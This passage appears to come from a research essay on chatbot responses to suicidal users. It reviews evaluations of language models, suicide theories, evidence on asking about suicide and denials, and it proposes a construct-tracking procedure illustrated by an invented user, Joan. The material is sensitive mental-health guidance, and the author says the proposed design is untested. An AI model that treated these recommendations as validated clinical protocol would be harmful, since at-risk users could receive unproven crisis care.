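The judge, GPT-5.4, is another source of uncertainty. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions, but the paper reports no check of GPT-5.4's flags against human ratings of the transcripts. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge could favor some providers. Such a bias is unlikely to explain the large gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and the Character.AI characters, but it could affect the smaller gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

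### Do the theories put a break at planning?

Liao and colleagues cite the interpersonal theory and the three-step theory as their reason for testing two stages. They say the theories establish that moving from ideation to planning is a qualitative shift that calls for a different kind of response. This misreads both theories, which distinguish ideation from attempts.

The interpersonal theory is closer to their reading, because its third hypothesis puts an intention between wanting to die and acting. But forming that intention depends on a reduced fear of death, and a person can intend to act without a detailed plan.

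The three-step theory has no planning step. It places two people with equally strong ideation and equal capability at the same step, even if only one has made a plan. Only O'Connor's model includes planning as a separate factor, as one of eight volitional moderators, and Liao and colleagues don't cite that model.

The evidence for a sharp break at planning is also weak. In the British cohort, having a plan did not predict attempts. The Columbia scale, which Liao and colleagues also use as a basis for their stages, treats a specific plan as more severe ideation.

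A chatbot should still respond urgently to a user who has a plan, because the user may act on it soon. This reason is practical and comes from crisis work. A designer who based the urgent response on the theories instead could assume that a user without a plan is at a safer stage, but some people attempt suicide without ever reporting a plan.

MIRROR-Eval also can't show which part of the planning version caused the difference. That version adds a plan, stronger intent and details of means or timing all at once, so it mixes planning with what the three-step theory calls practical capability. To separate them, the test would need one simulated user who has access to means but no plan, and another who has a plan but no access.

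The theories' other constructs hardly vary. All six simulated people feel hopeless and five feel trapped, so the test can't show whether a chatbot replies differently to someone who feels trapped than to someone who doesn't.

One of the published examples does involve burdensomeness, though. The 13-year-old girl began an ideation conversation by saying that she was tired of everything and that everyone would be better off without her. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in their first reply, although she had mentioned neither. So at least some current chatbots treat this kind of remark as a reason to ask, even without a public rule that names it. We can't tell from one conversation per model how reliably they do this, or whether they would respond the same way to a less obvious remark.

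### Fewer invitations to continue

MIRROR-Eval compares two fixed stages. An earlier study, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), looked at what happens as a user reveals more within one conversation. In July 2025, 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. In each conversation, the client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, including hopelessness, a depression diagnosis, past ideation and a past attempt. The factors came from the meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues, and their order differed among the five clients.

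The therapists rated 829 replies from a single open-source model, OLMo-2-32b, which was roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini. They recorded whether each reply named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific crisis resource and invited the client to keep talking.

Only 14 percent of the replies invited the client to continue, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5 percent in the first turn and 0.8 percent in the seventh. Both estimates are imprecise, but the decline was statistically significant.

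Over the same conversations, the odds that a reply acknowledged the risk rose by 62 percent about every two turns. For a disclosure of past suicidal ideation, the chance of acknowledgment was 27 percent in the first turn. At this rate, it would reach about 60 percent by the seventh. A user might find such a conversation discouraging, because the replies describe the situation as more and more serious while doing less to keep the conversation open.

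Judd and colleagues think this could make people feel dismissed and less willing to seek help. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how anyone felt. They also can't tell whether the disclosures caused the decline, because every turn added one risk factor and longer conversations therefore always contained more of them. Perhaps the model offered fewer invitations late in any conversation, whatever the topic. A comparison with equally long conversations about ordinary problems would have shown whether it did.

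Almost every reply expressed empathy, but the odds of a specific crisis resource were 40 times higher after users disclosed a past attempt than after they disclosed hopelessness, and 27 times higher after they disclosed past ideation. So the model's referrals, like the laws' triggers, depended mainly on explicit talk of suicide. Of the seven risk factors, hopelessness was the only one that the theories use to explain suicidal thoughts, and it seldom led to a referral by itself. That may be reasonable, since many hopeless people aren't suicidal, but then the model should at least ask about suicidal thoughts. It invited users to continue only about 20 percent of the time after they disclosed hopelessness.

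The exact rates are probably out of date, since OLMo-2-32b is far behind current models. The study is still useful because it includes therapist ratings of the replies, which MIRROR-Eval lacks.

### Labels from the interpersonal theory, with and without a protocol

If a model replies badly because it fails to identify what the user is going through, giving it that information should improve its reply. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models. Each model replied to the same 1,504 posts from the Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts in each of four conditions.

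In the first condition, the model received only the post and a request to respond with kindness and useful information. In the second, it also received labels from the interpersonal theory, produced by a classifier Shimgekar and colleagues built for the same forum. Each label came with a short description, such as "feeling like a burden or liability to others". In the third, the model received a protocol that clinicians had helped to write, but no labels. In the fourth, it received the protocol and a risk level derived from the labels.

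GPT-5-nano judged the responses without being shown which model or condition had produced them. It checked for 29 possible problems in five groups: missed signs of danger or distress, stigma, inaccurate information, agreement with harmful beliefs, and overconfidence. The table gives the share of responses with at least one problem.

| Model | Post only | Labels | Protocol | Protocol and risk level |
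|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

The labels significantly increased problems in the first four models and made no significant difference in the other four. The first four are the oldest, all released by March 2025, so the harm may be limited to older models. The protocol reduced problems to about 5 percent or less in every model.

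One benefit of the labels was that some models refused less often. Refusals here include responses that only refer the person to someone else or offer generic sympathy. With the labels, refusals fell from 12.9 to 1.2 percent of responses for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini. However, the responses as a whole contained more problems.

Most of the extra problems were in the first group, failures to respond to signs of danger or distress. For GPT-4o-mini, these rose from 38 to 55 percent of responses. This is surprising because the labels had told the model about the danger. One possible reason is that the prompt also told it not to mention the labels explicitly. The model may have taken this too broadly and avoided the subject of suicide altogether, which the judge would count as a failure to respond. Goel and colleagues did not test the labels without that instruction,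 so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the instruction.

The experiment also couldn't test whether a specific label leads to a more specific reply. The labels put the Reddit posts at the highest of three risk levels. The sample of 1,504 posts probably comes mostly from the 1,508 that received all three of the theory's main labels in the earlier study, since the two groups are almost the same size. If so, the models received nearly the same labels every time and never had to respond differently to someone who felt like a burden and someone who was lonely. Some of the labels were probably also wrong, given the earlier check of the classifier.

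Goel and colleagues also used two other collections of social media posts, whose labels only marked a post as being about self-harm. On one collection, adding the label lowered the share of responses with problems from 46 to 26 percent for MedGemma-1.5-4B but raised it from 44 to 65 percent for Gemma-3-27B. On the other, Gemma-3-27B gave inaccurate information in 63 percent of responses with the label and 14 percent without it, often by recommending unsuitable resources or too drastic a step. A correct fact about the user can therefore lead to a worse reply if the model can't use it appropriately.

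### What the protocol changes

The protocol gives much more direction. At the crisis level, the model must express concern for the person's safety, acknowledge their distress, give the 988 line and emergency options, encourage them to contact someone who can be with them, and ask whether they are safe. The response must stay under about 150 words and include no general advice, coping exercises or problem-solving.

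Some of the improvement is nearly guaranteed because the protocol's instructions overlap with the scoring criteria. The judge penalized responses that missed a sign of danger, gave inaccurate information or failed to refer the person to professionals. The protocol requires the model to name the danger and refer the person, and a short response with no advice contains few claims that could be inaccurate. The result therefore shows that even small models can follow clear instructions, and that these instructions fit the scoring well. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that a suicidal person would find the response helpful.

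The protocol might do worse in use than it does on single posts. Even if the first response of this kind is exactly right, a user who comes back every night and gets nearly the same 150 words might stop coming back. An experiment with one response per post can't detect that.

The protocol itself uses the interpersonal theory to sort people into risk levels, so the result doesn't compare theory with protocol. When the labels don't include a risk level, the model has to choose one. Under the protocol, it must choose the crisis level if the person expresses suicidal thoughts, or if they show burdensomeness, disconnection and a reduced fear of death together. Any two of those three factors, or hopelessness alone, are enough for the middle level. The requirement for all three is poorly supported, but it does little harm here because an expressed suicidal thought is enough for the crisis level.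 For the same reason, posts from a suicide forum can hardly test whether the theory-based part of the rule is useful.

Despite its name, the fourth condition, "Classification + Guidance", doesn't test the labels and the protocol together, because the model received only the resulting risk level and the instructions for it. On the Reddit posts, this condition was barely better than the protocol alone, except that Phi-4-mini's refusals fell from 10.7 percent of responses to 0.7 percent.

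The risk level mattered more on 243 posts about self-harm from X (formerly Twitter). With the protocol alone, 16.5 percent of Gemini-3.8-Flash's responses had problems, compared with 16.9 percent with no protocol. Adding the risk level reduced this to 2.1 percent. The drop for gpt-oss-20b was similar, from 7.4 to 2.1 percent. Perhaps the models underestimated the danger in these posts and chose the lowest level, at which the protocol tells them not to bring up suicide unless the post calls for it. An outside assessment did help here, when it determined which instructions the model followed, but it came from human annotators who had marked the posts as self-harm and involved none of the theory's constructs.

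## Which constructs should a chatbot track, and how should it track them across a conversation?

A chatbot should track the constructs that people express in words and that call for different replies, and use them to decide what to ask and say next. It should not combine them into a prediction of whether someone will attempt suicide, because most of them predict attempts poorly and even a fairly accurate test mostly flags people who will not make one. The design below combines research on questionnaires, daily surveys, clinicians and chatbots, but no one has tested it as a whole.

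### What to track, what to ask about and what to leave alone

A chatbot should track a construct from the first message if people express it without prompting and knowing about it would improve the reply. Once a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot should also ask about facts that matter a great deal for safety but that people seldom volunteer. It should neither track nor ask about constructs that are hard to detect in text and wouldn't change the reply.

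| Construct | Use | How it might sound | How fast it changes | How well text shows it | How well it forecasts an attempt | What it should change in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation and intent | track | "I hope I don't wake up" | within hours | well if stated, less well if hinted | moderately | ask how strong the thoughts are and whether the person might act on them; offer a crisis line |
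| Pain | track | "It hurts all the time" | unclear, perhaps more slowly than ideation | fairly well | well in a few studies | ask what hurts before suggesting anything |
| Hopelessness | track | "This is never going to get better" | within hours | well | weakly | don't agree that nothing can change, and don't promise that it will |
| Burdensomeness | track | "They'd manage better without me" | within hours | well | mixed results | ask what the person means, and ask about suicide |
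| Belongingness or connectedness | track | "Nobody would notice", "I keep going for my son" | within hours for loneliness | loneliness fairly well, reasons for living poorly | mixed results | help the person reach someone |
| Defeat and entrapment | track | "I've lost, and I can't get out of this" | within an hour or two | probably well, but little tested | well in one study of repeated self-harm | ask what the trap is and which part of it could change |
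| Planning | ask after disclosure | "I've decided when" | people can make and drop plans quickly | only if stated | conflicting results | turn to safety now and to someone who can be there |
| Access to means | ask after disclosure | "I have what I'd need" | from day to day | only if mentioned | promising, but from few attempts | ask who could help make the home safer |
| Past attempts | ask after disclosure | "I tried once before" | only with a new attempt | moderately | more consistently than the rest | ask what helped last time |
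| Fearlessness about death | leave alone | "Dying doesn't scare me" | studies disagree | poorly | poorly | nothing |
| Exposure to others' suicide | leave alone | "My uncle took his own life" | only with a new event | poorly | weakly | respond to the loss |

Some of these placements are debatable. Planning could belong with the constructs to track, but the evidence on it conflicts. It did not predict attempts in the British cohort. However, *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019), the meta-analysis of 71 studies that Jollant and Leon cite, found an odds ratio of 8.5 for later death by suicide among people with plans, compared with 3.0 for a wish to die. Those figures come from only four studies of plans and two of a wish to die, and they concern deaths, not attempts. The chatbot should wait to ask about plans because a user who has only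 said that they feel lonely may find the question alarming or absurd. If a user mentions a plan or access to means unprompted, the chatbot should treat that as a disclosure and respond at once.

A chatbot should also wait to ask about past attempts until it knows whether the user is suicidal now, because it can do little with the answer before then. The answer is still important. In the Canadian hospital study by Tsai and colleagues, patients with a past attempt were much more likely than the rest to attempt suicide during follow-up.

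Entrapment may need a prompt response. Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) surveyed 91 German psychotherapy outpatients ten times a day for a week in *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*. Internal entrapment (feeling trapped in one's own mind) predicted more ideation at the next survey, 30 to 120 minutes later, with a coefficient of 0.13. External entrapment (feeling trapped by circumstances such as debts or a bad job) predicted it only from the second following survey onward, and more weakly (0.05). This suggests that a chatbot should respond to internal entrapment first and can take more time over external entrapment.

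But each kind of entrapment was measured with only one question. The internal one was about being "in a deep hole" and didn't mention thoughts or feelings, and the external one was about seeing no way out of the current situation. People could easily give the same answer to both. Earlier ideation was also a much stronger predictor (0.38 to 0.42) than either kind of entrapment.

Loneliness changes quickly too. In *Temporal interaction of suicidal ideations and behaviors with loneliness*, a small study of people with persistent depression, change within individuals accounted for 70 to 80 percent of the variation in most loneliness scores and about 40 percent of the variation in ideation. A remark about loneliness from days ago is therefore poor evidence of how lonely the person is now.

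There is a fairly strong case against tracking fearlessness about death. Kivelä and colleagues describe a study of 74 inpatients whose capability for suicide, including fear of dying, changed substantially from day to day, while the Australian study found acquired capability fairly stable. Whichever is right, the answer to "Are you afraid of dying?" would not improve a chatbot's reply. If a user volunteers that death doesn't scare them, the chatbot should ask about suicidal thoughts because the user has brought up death, without trying to estimate their capability.

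It is harder to decide whether a chatbot should track exposure to suicide. Hill, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt*, found that people exposed to someone else's suicide or attempt had higher odds of later suicidal behavior. If a user has recently lost someone to suicide, the chatbot has good reason to ask how they are coping and whether they have had suicidal thoughts themselves. But it has little reason to probe for old losses, or to treat them as a sign of risk in later conversations.

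The three theories also leave out some ordinary signs of distress. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman examined the records of 157 patients who died by suicide. In the last 30 days of life, most had signs of anxiety or agitation and problems with sleep, along with a history of ideation or attempts. Many people who never become suicidal also sleep badly, so these signs can't serve as a test, but they are still a reason for a chatbot to ask a sleepless, agitated user how bad the nights get.

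### Does asking about suicide do harm?

The evidence mostly suggests that asking someone about suicide does not put the idea into their head, as many people fear. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies of people who answered questions about suicide or saw other material about it. Ideation fell slightly afterward, by 0.13 standard deviations, and suicidal behavior was less likely (odds ratio 0.71). The fall in ideation was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, found no significant harm.

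These people had agreed to take part in research, and a research team asked them the questions. A chatbot's question may surprise someone who wanted help with a cover letter. The benefits of being asked are also small enough that a chatbot should ask in order to learn the answer, and shouldn't treat the question as help in itself.

However, a large cohort study, *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use*, found that internet users who disclosed suicidal thoughts online later had more of them. The paper treats this as an effect of disclosing, but people may also be more likely to disclose when they are already getting worse. The study also examined what people chose to reveal online, not how they answered a direct question. It is better evidence that the response to a disclosure matters than that chatbots should avoid asking about suicidal thoughts.

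Repeated questions need more care. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* compared people who answered surveys about suicidal thoughts for 14 days with people who answered surveys about other negative experiences. The groups did not differ in ideation, attempts or self-harm. But group averages can be similar even if a few people react badly. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people who had answered such surveys for about six months after leaving a psychiatric hospital. Some said a survey had occasionally triggered or strengthened suicidal thoughts, but none said it had led them to act.

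A chatbot should ask plainly when it has a reason to, and ask again only when something has changed. Asking in every reply would probably annoy most users and might make a few feel worse.

The wording of the question matters as well. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* asked 1,570 people whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. Of the 332 who said no, 14 percent then reported a thought such as "maybe I should kill myself", and another 38 percent reported only passive thoughts, such as wishing they were dead. Many probably decided that their thoughts weren't serious enough to count. If a user says no to a question about killing themselves, a chatbot could later ask about not wanting to be alive.

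The question should also avoid suggesting an answer. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier research showing that the way doctors phrase a question biases the answer. "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" is better than "You're not thinking of suicide, are you?", which sounds like a request for reassurance.

A chatbot that waits for users to mention suicidal thoughts would miss many of the people who have them. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a language model estimated people's need for support from what they wrote about themselves, and it did significantly better once the researchers added an explicit question about suicidal thoughts. Without that question, people's descriptions left out much of the relevant information.

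### Why a denial does not settle the matter

Many people who are suicidal say they aren't. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) reports on psychologist Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies. About half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them when a researcher or health professional asked. About half of those who died by suicide, and 30 percent of those who made an attempt, had denied ideation in the week or month before. In one study, nearly 60 percent of people who reported ideation in an app denied it by telephone less than 24 hours later.

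Tsai and colleagues cite a higher estimate from a 2003 study, in which more than 78 percent of psychiatric inpatients who died by suicide had denied ideation or intent the last time they spoke to staff about it. Patients who admitted to such thoughts probably received closer care, so those who denied them may be overrepresented among the deaths. The meta-analysis by McHugh and colleagues also found that ideation had low sensitivity, but the assessment was often years before the death, and many of the people who died may not have been suicidal when they were assessed.

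*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* helps explain the denials. Researchers interviewed 26 adults who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no thoughts of self-harm on a health questionnaire. Many said the answer had been true when they gave it. Others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened next. A few did not want to worry other people. One man said he never felt suicidal for days beforehand, but would have said yes if someone had asked whether he felt emotionally overwhelmed.

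A denial can be true but short-lived, which is a reason to record when the person gave it. People may also falsely deny because they are afraid of the response, and that is a reason not to respond to the slightest hint with a page of emergency numbers.

A denial is still useful evidence. Suppose 1,000 users talk about being a burden, 200 of them are having suicidal thoughts, and half of those 200 deny it. If the other 800 truthfully say no, 100 of the 900 denials are false. A denial therefore lowers the chance that a user is having suicidal thoughts from 20 percent to about 11 percent. The chatbot should generally accept a denial but keep monitoring what the user says. Repeatedly questioning people who have said no would teach them that answering honestly doesn't stop the questions.

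### What to do after a disclosure

The best-supported brief response to a disclosure is safety planning, in which a person works out in advance what to do when suicidal thoughts come. The plan usually lists their warning signs, coping strategies, people to contact, professional services and ways to make their surroundings safer. Much of what a chatbot has tracked can go into it. If a user has said that the thoughts come when they lie awake, the plan can list that as a warning sign in their own words, and the friend they mentioned earlier may be someone to contact.

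*Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes the most encouraging study, which covered 1,640 emergency department patients at five US veterans' hospitals. Over six months, patients who made a safety plan and received follow-up phone calls were about 45 percent less likely to engage in suicidal behavior than patients who received usual care, and about twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health visit. The study did not randomly assign patients to treatments, and it can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls.

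Follow-up calls may matter a good deal to how well safety plans work. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found five studies of safety planning on its own in young people. In these studies, safety planning was not associated with less suicidal ideation or fewer attempts, but the risk of bias was moderate to high, so this doesn't show that plans are useless for them. The review *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* concludes that plans seem to work better alongside follow-up calls and coordinated care than alone.

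A chatbot can help someone write a safety plan at any hour, but a trained practitioner normally does this with the patient, and no study has shown that a chatbot's check-in can replace a call from a person. The plan should therefore include at least one person who knows about it.

Some chatbots instead try to get a promise from the user. In *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 follow five steps: calm the user, build trust, find the source of the crisis, seek solutions and obtain a commitment not to self-harm for the time being. Twenty psychology professionals tried it and rated it highly, but nobody at risk used it. The third step resembles what a construct-based chatbot would do. The last step worries me more as a script than as a goal, because a frightened user can easily make the promise just to end the conversation.

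Many users will refuse help, and chatbots respond to refusal very differently. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every conversation included a recommendation of outside help, and 73 percent of first replies also asked about the user's safety. The simulated user then refused up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal but asked about safety in every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through nearly all ten refusals but asked about safety in only 2 percent of its replies.

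Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help after a refusal, 2 percent asked what was stopping them. This looks like the biggest missed opportunity, because a person who fears the police needs a different answer from one who can't face speaking aloud. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has tested which kind of persistence helps. Their simulated users also never explained their refusals, though many real people would.

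### The tracking procedure

1. Check each new message for an attempt in progress, an intention to act soon or a plan. If there is one, respond to the danger immediately and leave the other steps for later.
2. Look for signals of the tracked constructs. For each one, record the turn, the exact wording, whether the user stated the construct or the chatbot inferred it, whether it is past or present, and whom it concerns.
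3. If a signal is unclear and the answer would change the reply, ask what the user means. If it suggests that the user may not want to live, ask about suicide directly.
4. When the user corrects an entry, mark it as corrected and stop using it. Add new information beside the old entry with its own turn number.
5. Record a denial as the answer to one question at one time. Ask again, in different words, only if a new signal appears.
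6. After a disclosure, ask about plans, access to means and past attempts, one question at a time, and start a safety plan. If the user refuses help, record the reason or ask for it.
7. Base the reply on the latest entries about the user. Use the user's own words and never the name of a construct.

The user's exact words matter because a label alone hides the chatbot's mistakes. An entry that reads only "Perceived burdensomeness, turn 5" looks like a fact, but adding the user's words, "they need the room," lets the chatbot or a human reviewer check later how weak the inference was.

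Other systems already make some of these distinctions. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses language models to simulate users, and its record separates what has happened in the conversation from the user's inferred beliefs, goals and emotions. It also tells the model to describe the state as it stands now, not as it was at the start. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) separates the user's current state from stored memories and describes the state with two probabilities:

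p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) and p(oₜ | sₜ)

The first is the probability of the user's state s at turn t, given the previous state and the chatbot's last action a. The second is the probability of the user's words o, given that state. The same words can come from different states, so the chatbot sometimes has to ask. The chatbot's replies can also change the state, so a user who goes quiet after a clumsy reply may not have recovered. Neither system was built for suicidal users. A chatbot can follow the steps without calculating these probabilities.

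When a chatbot's memory spans several conversations, it needs a rule for old entries. A past suicide attempt remains part of the person's history, but hopelessness they reported last week may have changed and is only a reason to ask about it again. The chatbot should start from the person's own account of how they are now, because a greeting that assumes they are still in crisis could be as wrong as one that ignores the crisis.

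Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, tested what a chatbot with memory does after a crisis. They built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 people, ran 60 sessions for each simulation and inserted a crisis halfway through most of them. Even with memory, the chatbot often left out support that clinicians expected after a suicidal crisis. This happened in 59 percent of sessions when the user never returned to the subject, and in 31 percent when the user did. The most common omissions were following up and suggesting a plan for next steps.

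The chatbot also gave some users advice too early, such as long-term plans for someone who was still struggling, most often when recovery had stalled. To judge this, Min and colleagues assigned each user a stage of recovery. A user moved up one stage only after two separate messages that showed improvement, but any new crisis returned them to the first stage immediately. They used this rule for scoring, not for running the chatbot, but it would also work well for a chatbot's record of a user. The chatbot should change its reply after one alarming message, but it shouldn't disregard a week of despair because of one cheerful message.

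Remembering what users say can discourage them from disclosing suicidal thoughts, because fear of losing control is one reason people deny having them. A chatbot should tell users what it keeps, let them correct it, and be honest about when a human might see it. Some people will then say less, but that is better than promising them privacy and breaking the promise.

### A conversation with Joan

Joan is an invented user. She is 61 and moved into her daughter's spare room after a stroke ended her job as a school cook.

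At turn 1, a user asks for a polite text to cancel dinner with her old colleagues, and the chatbot writes it. At turn 2, she adds that this is the third time and that they've stopped expecting her. The chatbot records possible loneliness and asks whether she would have liked to go. At turn 3, she jokes that her daughter's stairs will be the death of her. Because this is an idiom, the chatbot leaves the record unchanged and replies about the stairs.

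At turn 4, Joan mentions that years ago, after a divorce, her sister said she wanted to die, and that her sister is fine now. The chatbot records this as the sister's past ideation and asks what that time was like for Joan. At turn 5, Joan writes that they'd all get on better without her. She may be talking about moving out of the spare room or about dying. The chatbot replies that this sounds like a painful thing to believe and asks whether she is having thoughts of suicide.

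She says no, nothing like that; her daughter is pregnant and needs the room. The chatbot corrects the entry about being a burden and records the denial. At turn 6, it accepts her answer, offers no crisis line and asks what living there is like for her.

At turn 7 Joan writes that she lies awake, can't see a way out, and that nothing she does will change it. These are new signals, so the chatbot asks again in different words. It asks what is worst about those nights and whether she ever feels she doesn't want to be alive. At turn 8 she answers that she sometimes hopes she won't wake up, but wouldn't do anything. The chatbot thanks her for telling it, gives her a crisis line, and asks whether she has thought about when or how she might end her life.

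At turn 9 she says that she hasn't planned anything, that she tried once in her twenties, and that she isn't going to ring a stranger. The chatbot asks what puts her off about a stranger, what helped in her twenties, and whether she could talk to someone she knows. It doesn't repeat the number. At turn 10 she says that she could ring Carol from the school kitchen, but that Carol would only worry.

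In the last reply, the chatbot says that a friend may prefer being worried to not knowing, and offers to help with a short message to Carol tonight. It suggests that she treat lying awake as the warning sign, tell Carol or her daughter when it happens, and contact the crisis line if neither answers. It also asks whether there is anything in the house she would feel safer without, and whether her daughter could look after it.

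| Turn | Joan's words | Construct | Stated or inferred | Time | Whom it concerns | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "They've stopped expecting me" | belongingness | inferred | present | Joan | she names Carol at turn 10 |
| 4 | "She said she wanted to die" | ideation | stated | past | her sister | none |
| 5 | "They'd all get on better without me" | burdensomeness | inferred | present | Joan | corrected at turn 6 |
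| 6 | "No, nothing like that" | ideation | denied | present | Joan | new answer at turn 8 |
| 7 | "I can't see a way out" | entrapment | stated | present | Joan | none |
| 7 | "Nothing I do will change it" | hopelessness | stated | present | Joan | none |
| 8 | "Sometimes I hope I won't wake up" | passive ideation | stated | present | Joan | none |
| 8 | "I wouldn't do anything" | intent | denied | present | Joan | none |
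| 9 | "I haven't planned anything" | planning | denied | present | Joan | none |
| 9 | "I tried once, in my twenties" | past attempt | stated | past | Joan | none |
| 10 | "I could ring Carol" | connectedness | stated | present | Joan | none |
| 10 | "She'd only worry" | burdensomeness | inferred | present | Joan | none |

The chatbot should keep the denial at turn 6 in its record. Joan may have been hiding something or may not have thought of her wish as suicidal, and the chatbot doesn't need to decide which. The correction was right about the room, but her remark about Carol suggests that the chatbot's first guess was partly right. If she returns three days later to ask for a recipe, the chatbot should help with the recipe and ask whether she got hold of Carol and how her nights have been.

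### Keywords and scores on the same conversation

A keyword trigger for words such as "suicide", "die" and "death" would fire at turns 3 and 4, on the mentions of the stairs and the sister. It would miss all of Joan's own signals, including her wish not to wake up. A longer list would catch that phrase, but it would also flag people who are worried about not waking up from an anesthetic. Companies' current detectors are language models and should do much better, but a trigger that only switches a crisis message on or off doesn't determine what the rest of the reply should say.

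A summed score does better. If each construct that applies to Joan adds one point, she has one point at turn 2, two at turn 5, four at turn 7, five at turn 8 and six at turn 9. A threshold of four would flag her at turn 7, one message before she disclosed anything.

A simple sum also has drawbacks. It tends to rise as a conversation gets longer, whether or not the person is getting worse. It would keep the point for burdensomeness after her correction unless it was designed to remove it. At turn 10 she still has six points, though she has just named someone she could call. Another user with six points might have nobody to call, and the best reply to that user would be quite different.

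The severity scale that Liao and colleagues used to score conversations is simpler than either. It rates each user message as showing no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, explicit planning or an actual attempt. Joan would probably move from no risk to early signs at turn 5 and to suicidal thoughts at turn 8. These ratings are a good guide to how urgent the reply should be, but not to whether it should talk about the spare room, the nights or Carol.

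### Should constructs guide the reply at all?

The main argument for tracking constructs is that a suicidal person needs a response to their own reasons for being suicidal. Obegi told Psychiatric News that professionals explore why someone is depressed but tend to go straight to a risk assessment when someone is suicidal. McHugh and colleagues conclude that clinicians should ask about ideation because it is a sign of distress, even though it predicts suicide poorly. Constructs give a chatbot a short list of reasons to listen for. They also make its mistakes less harmful, because a chatbot that guesses the wrong reason asks a question the user can answer, whereas an incorrect risk score may lead to a call to emergency services.

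There are serious objections to this approach. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, labels from the interpersonal theory made some models' replies worse, while a plain protocol improved every model's. Tracking six constructs and asking about three more gives a chatbot more chances to misread someone than following one short protocol does. Users may also find it creepy to learn that software has been keeping notes on whether they feel like a burden. And a company that has people review worrying conversations needs a threshold for choosing them, which in effect reintroduces a score. A fixed score at least treats users consistently, and an auditor can check it.

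I don't think these objections defeat the design, but they limit it. A simple severity rule should set the level of urgency, which the constructs can raise but never lower. A user who states an intention to act needs the same immediate response whether or not they seem lonely. The constructs should matter mainly in the less urgent part of the conversation, where the chatbot has time to ask questions and the protocol gives little guidance.

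Simulations could test part of this. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used simulated users with four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate, who differed in how openly they disclosed it. Clinicians and a language model then rated the conversations. Researchers could use these simulated users to compare a chatbot that has only a short protocol with one that also has the record. They could add users who deny suicidal thoughts at first, correct the chatbot's wrong guess or talk about someone else. If the record didn't lead to better questions or fewer false alarms, the simpler chatbot would be the better choice. Even a good result wouldn't show whether someone like Joan would ring Carol.

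## Can a chatbot worsen or ease the states it tracks?

A chatbot's replies can change the states it tracks. Joan may feel less alone if the chatbot helps her write to Carol, but she may end up more alone if she finds it easier to talk to than Carol. Researchers have some good evidence about how chatbots affect loneliness, but much less about how they affect burdensomeness, hopelessness, entrapment and capability.

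### Company, or a substitute for people

A chatbot can keep someone company at any hour, which might ease the loneliness component of thwarted belongingness. It can do little about the other component, the lack of mutual care, because it doesn't need the user's help.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with the warmer versions became more attached. They were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But their social health score, which combined loneliness and social connection, was only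 0.04 standard deviations better than that of people with the colder versions (95 percent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10).

The trial also assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. Those who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations, −0.11 to −0.01). They did about as well as a separate group that had talked to the chatbot only once, so the personal conversations were probably unhelpful rather than harmful. But these are averages for the general public and could hide larger effects on the few participants who were suicidal.

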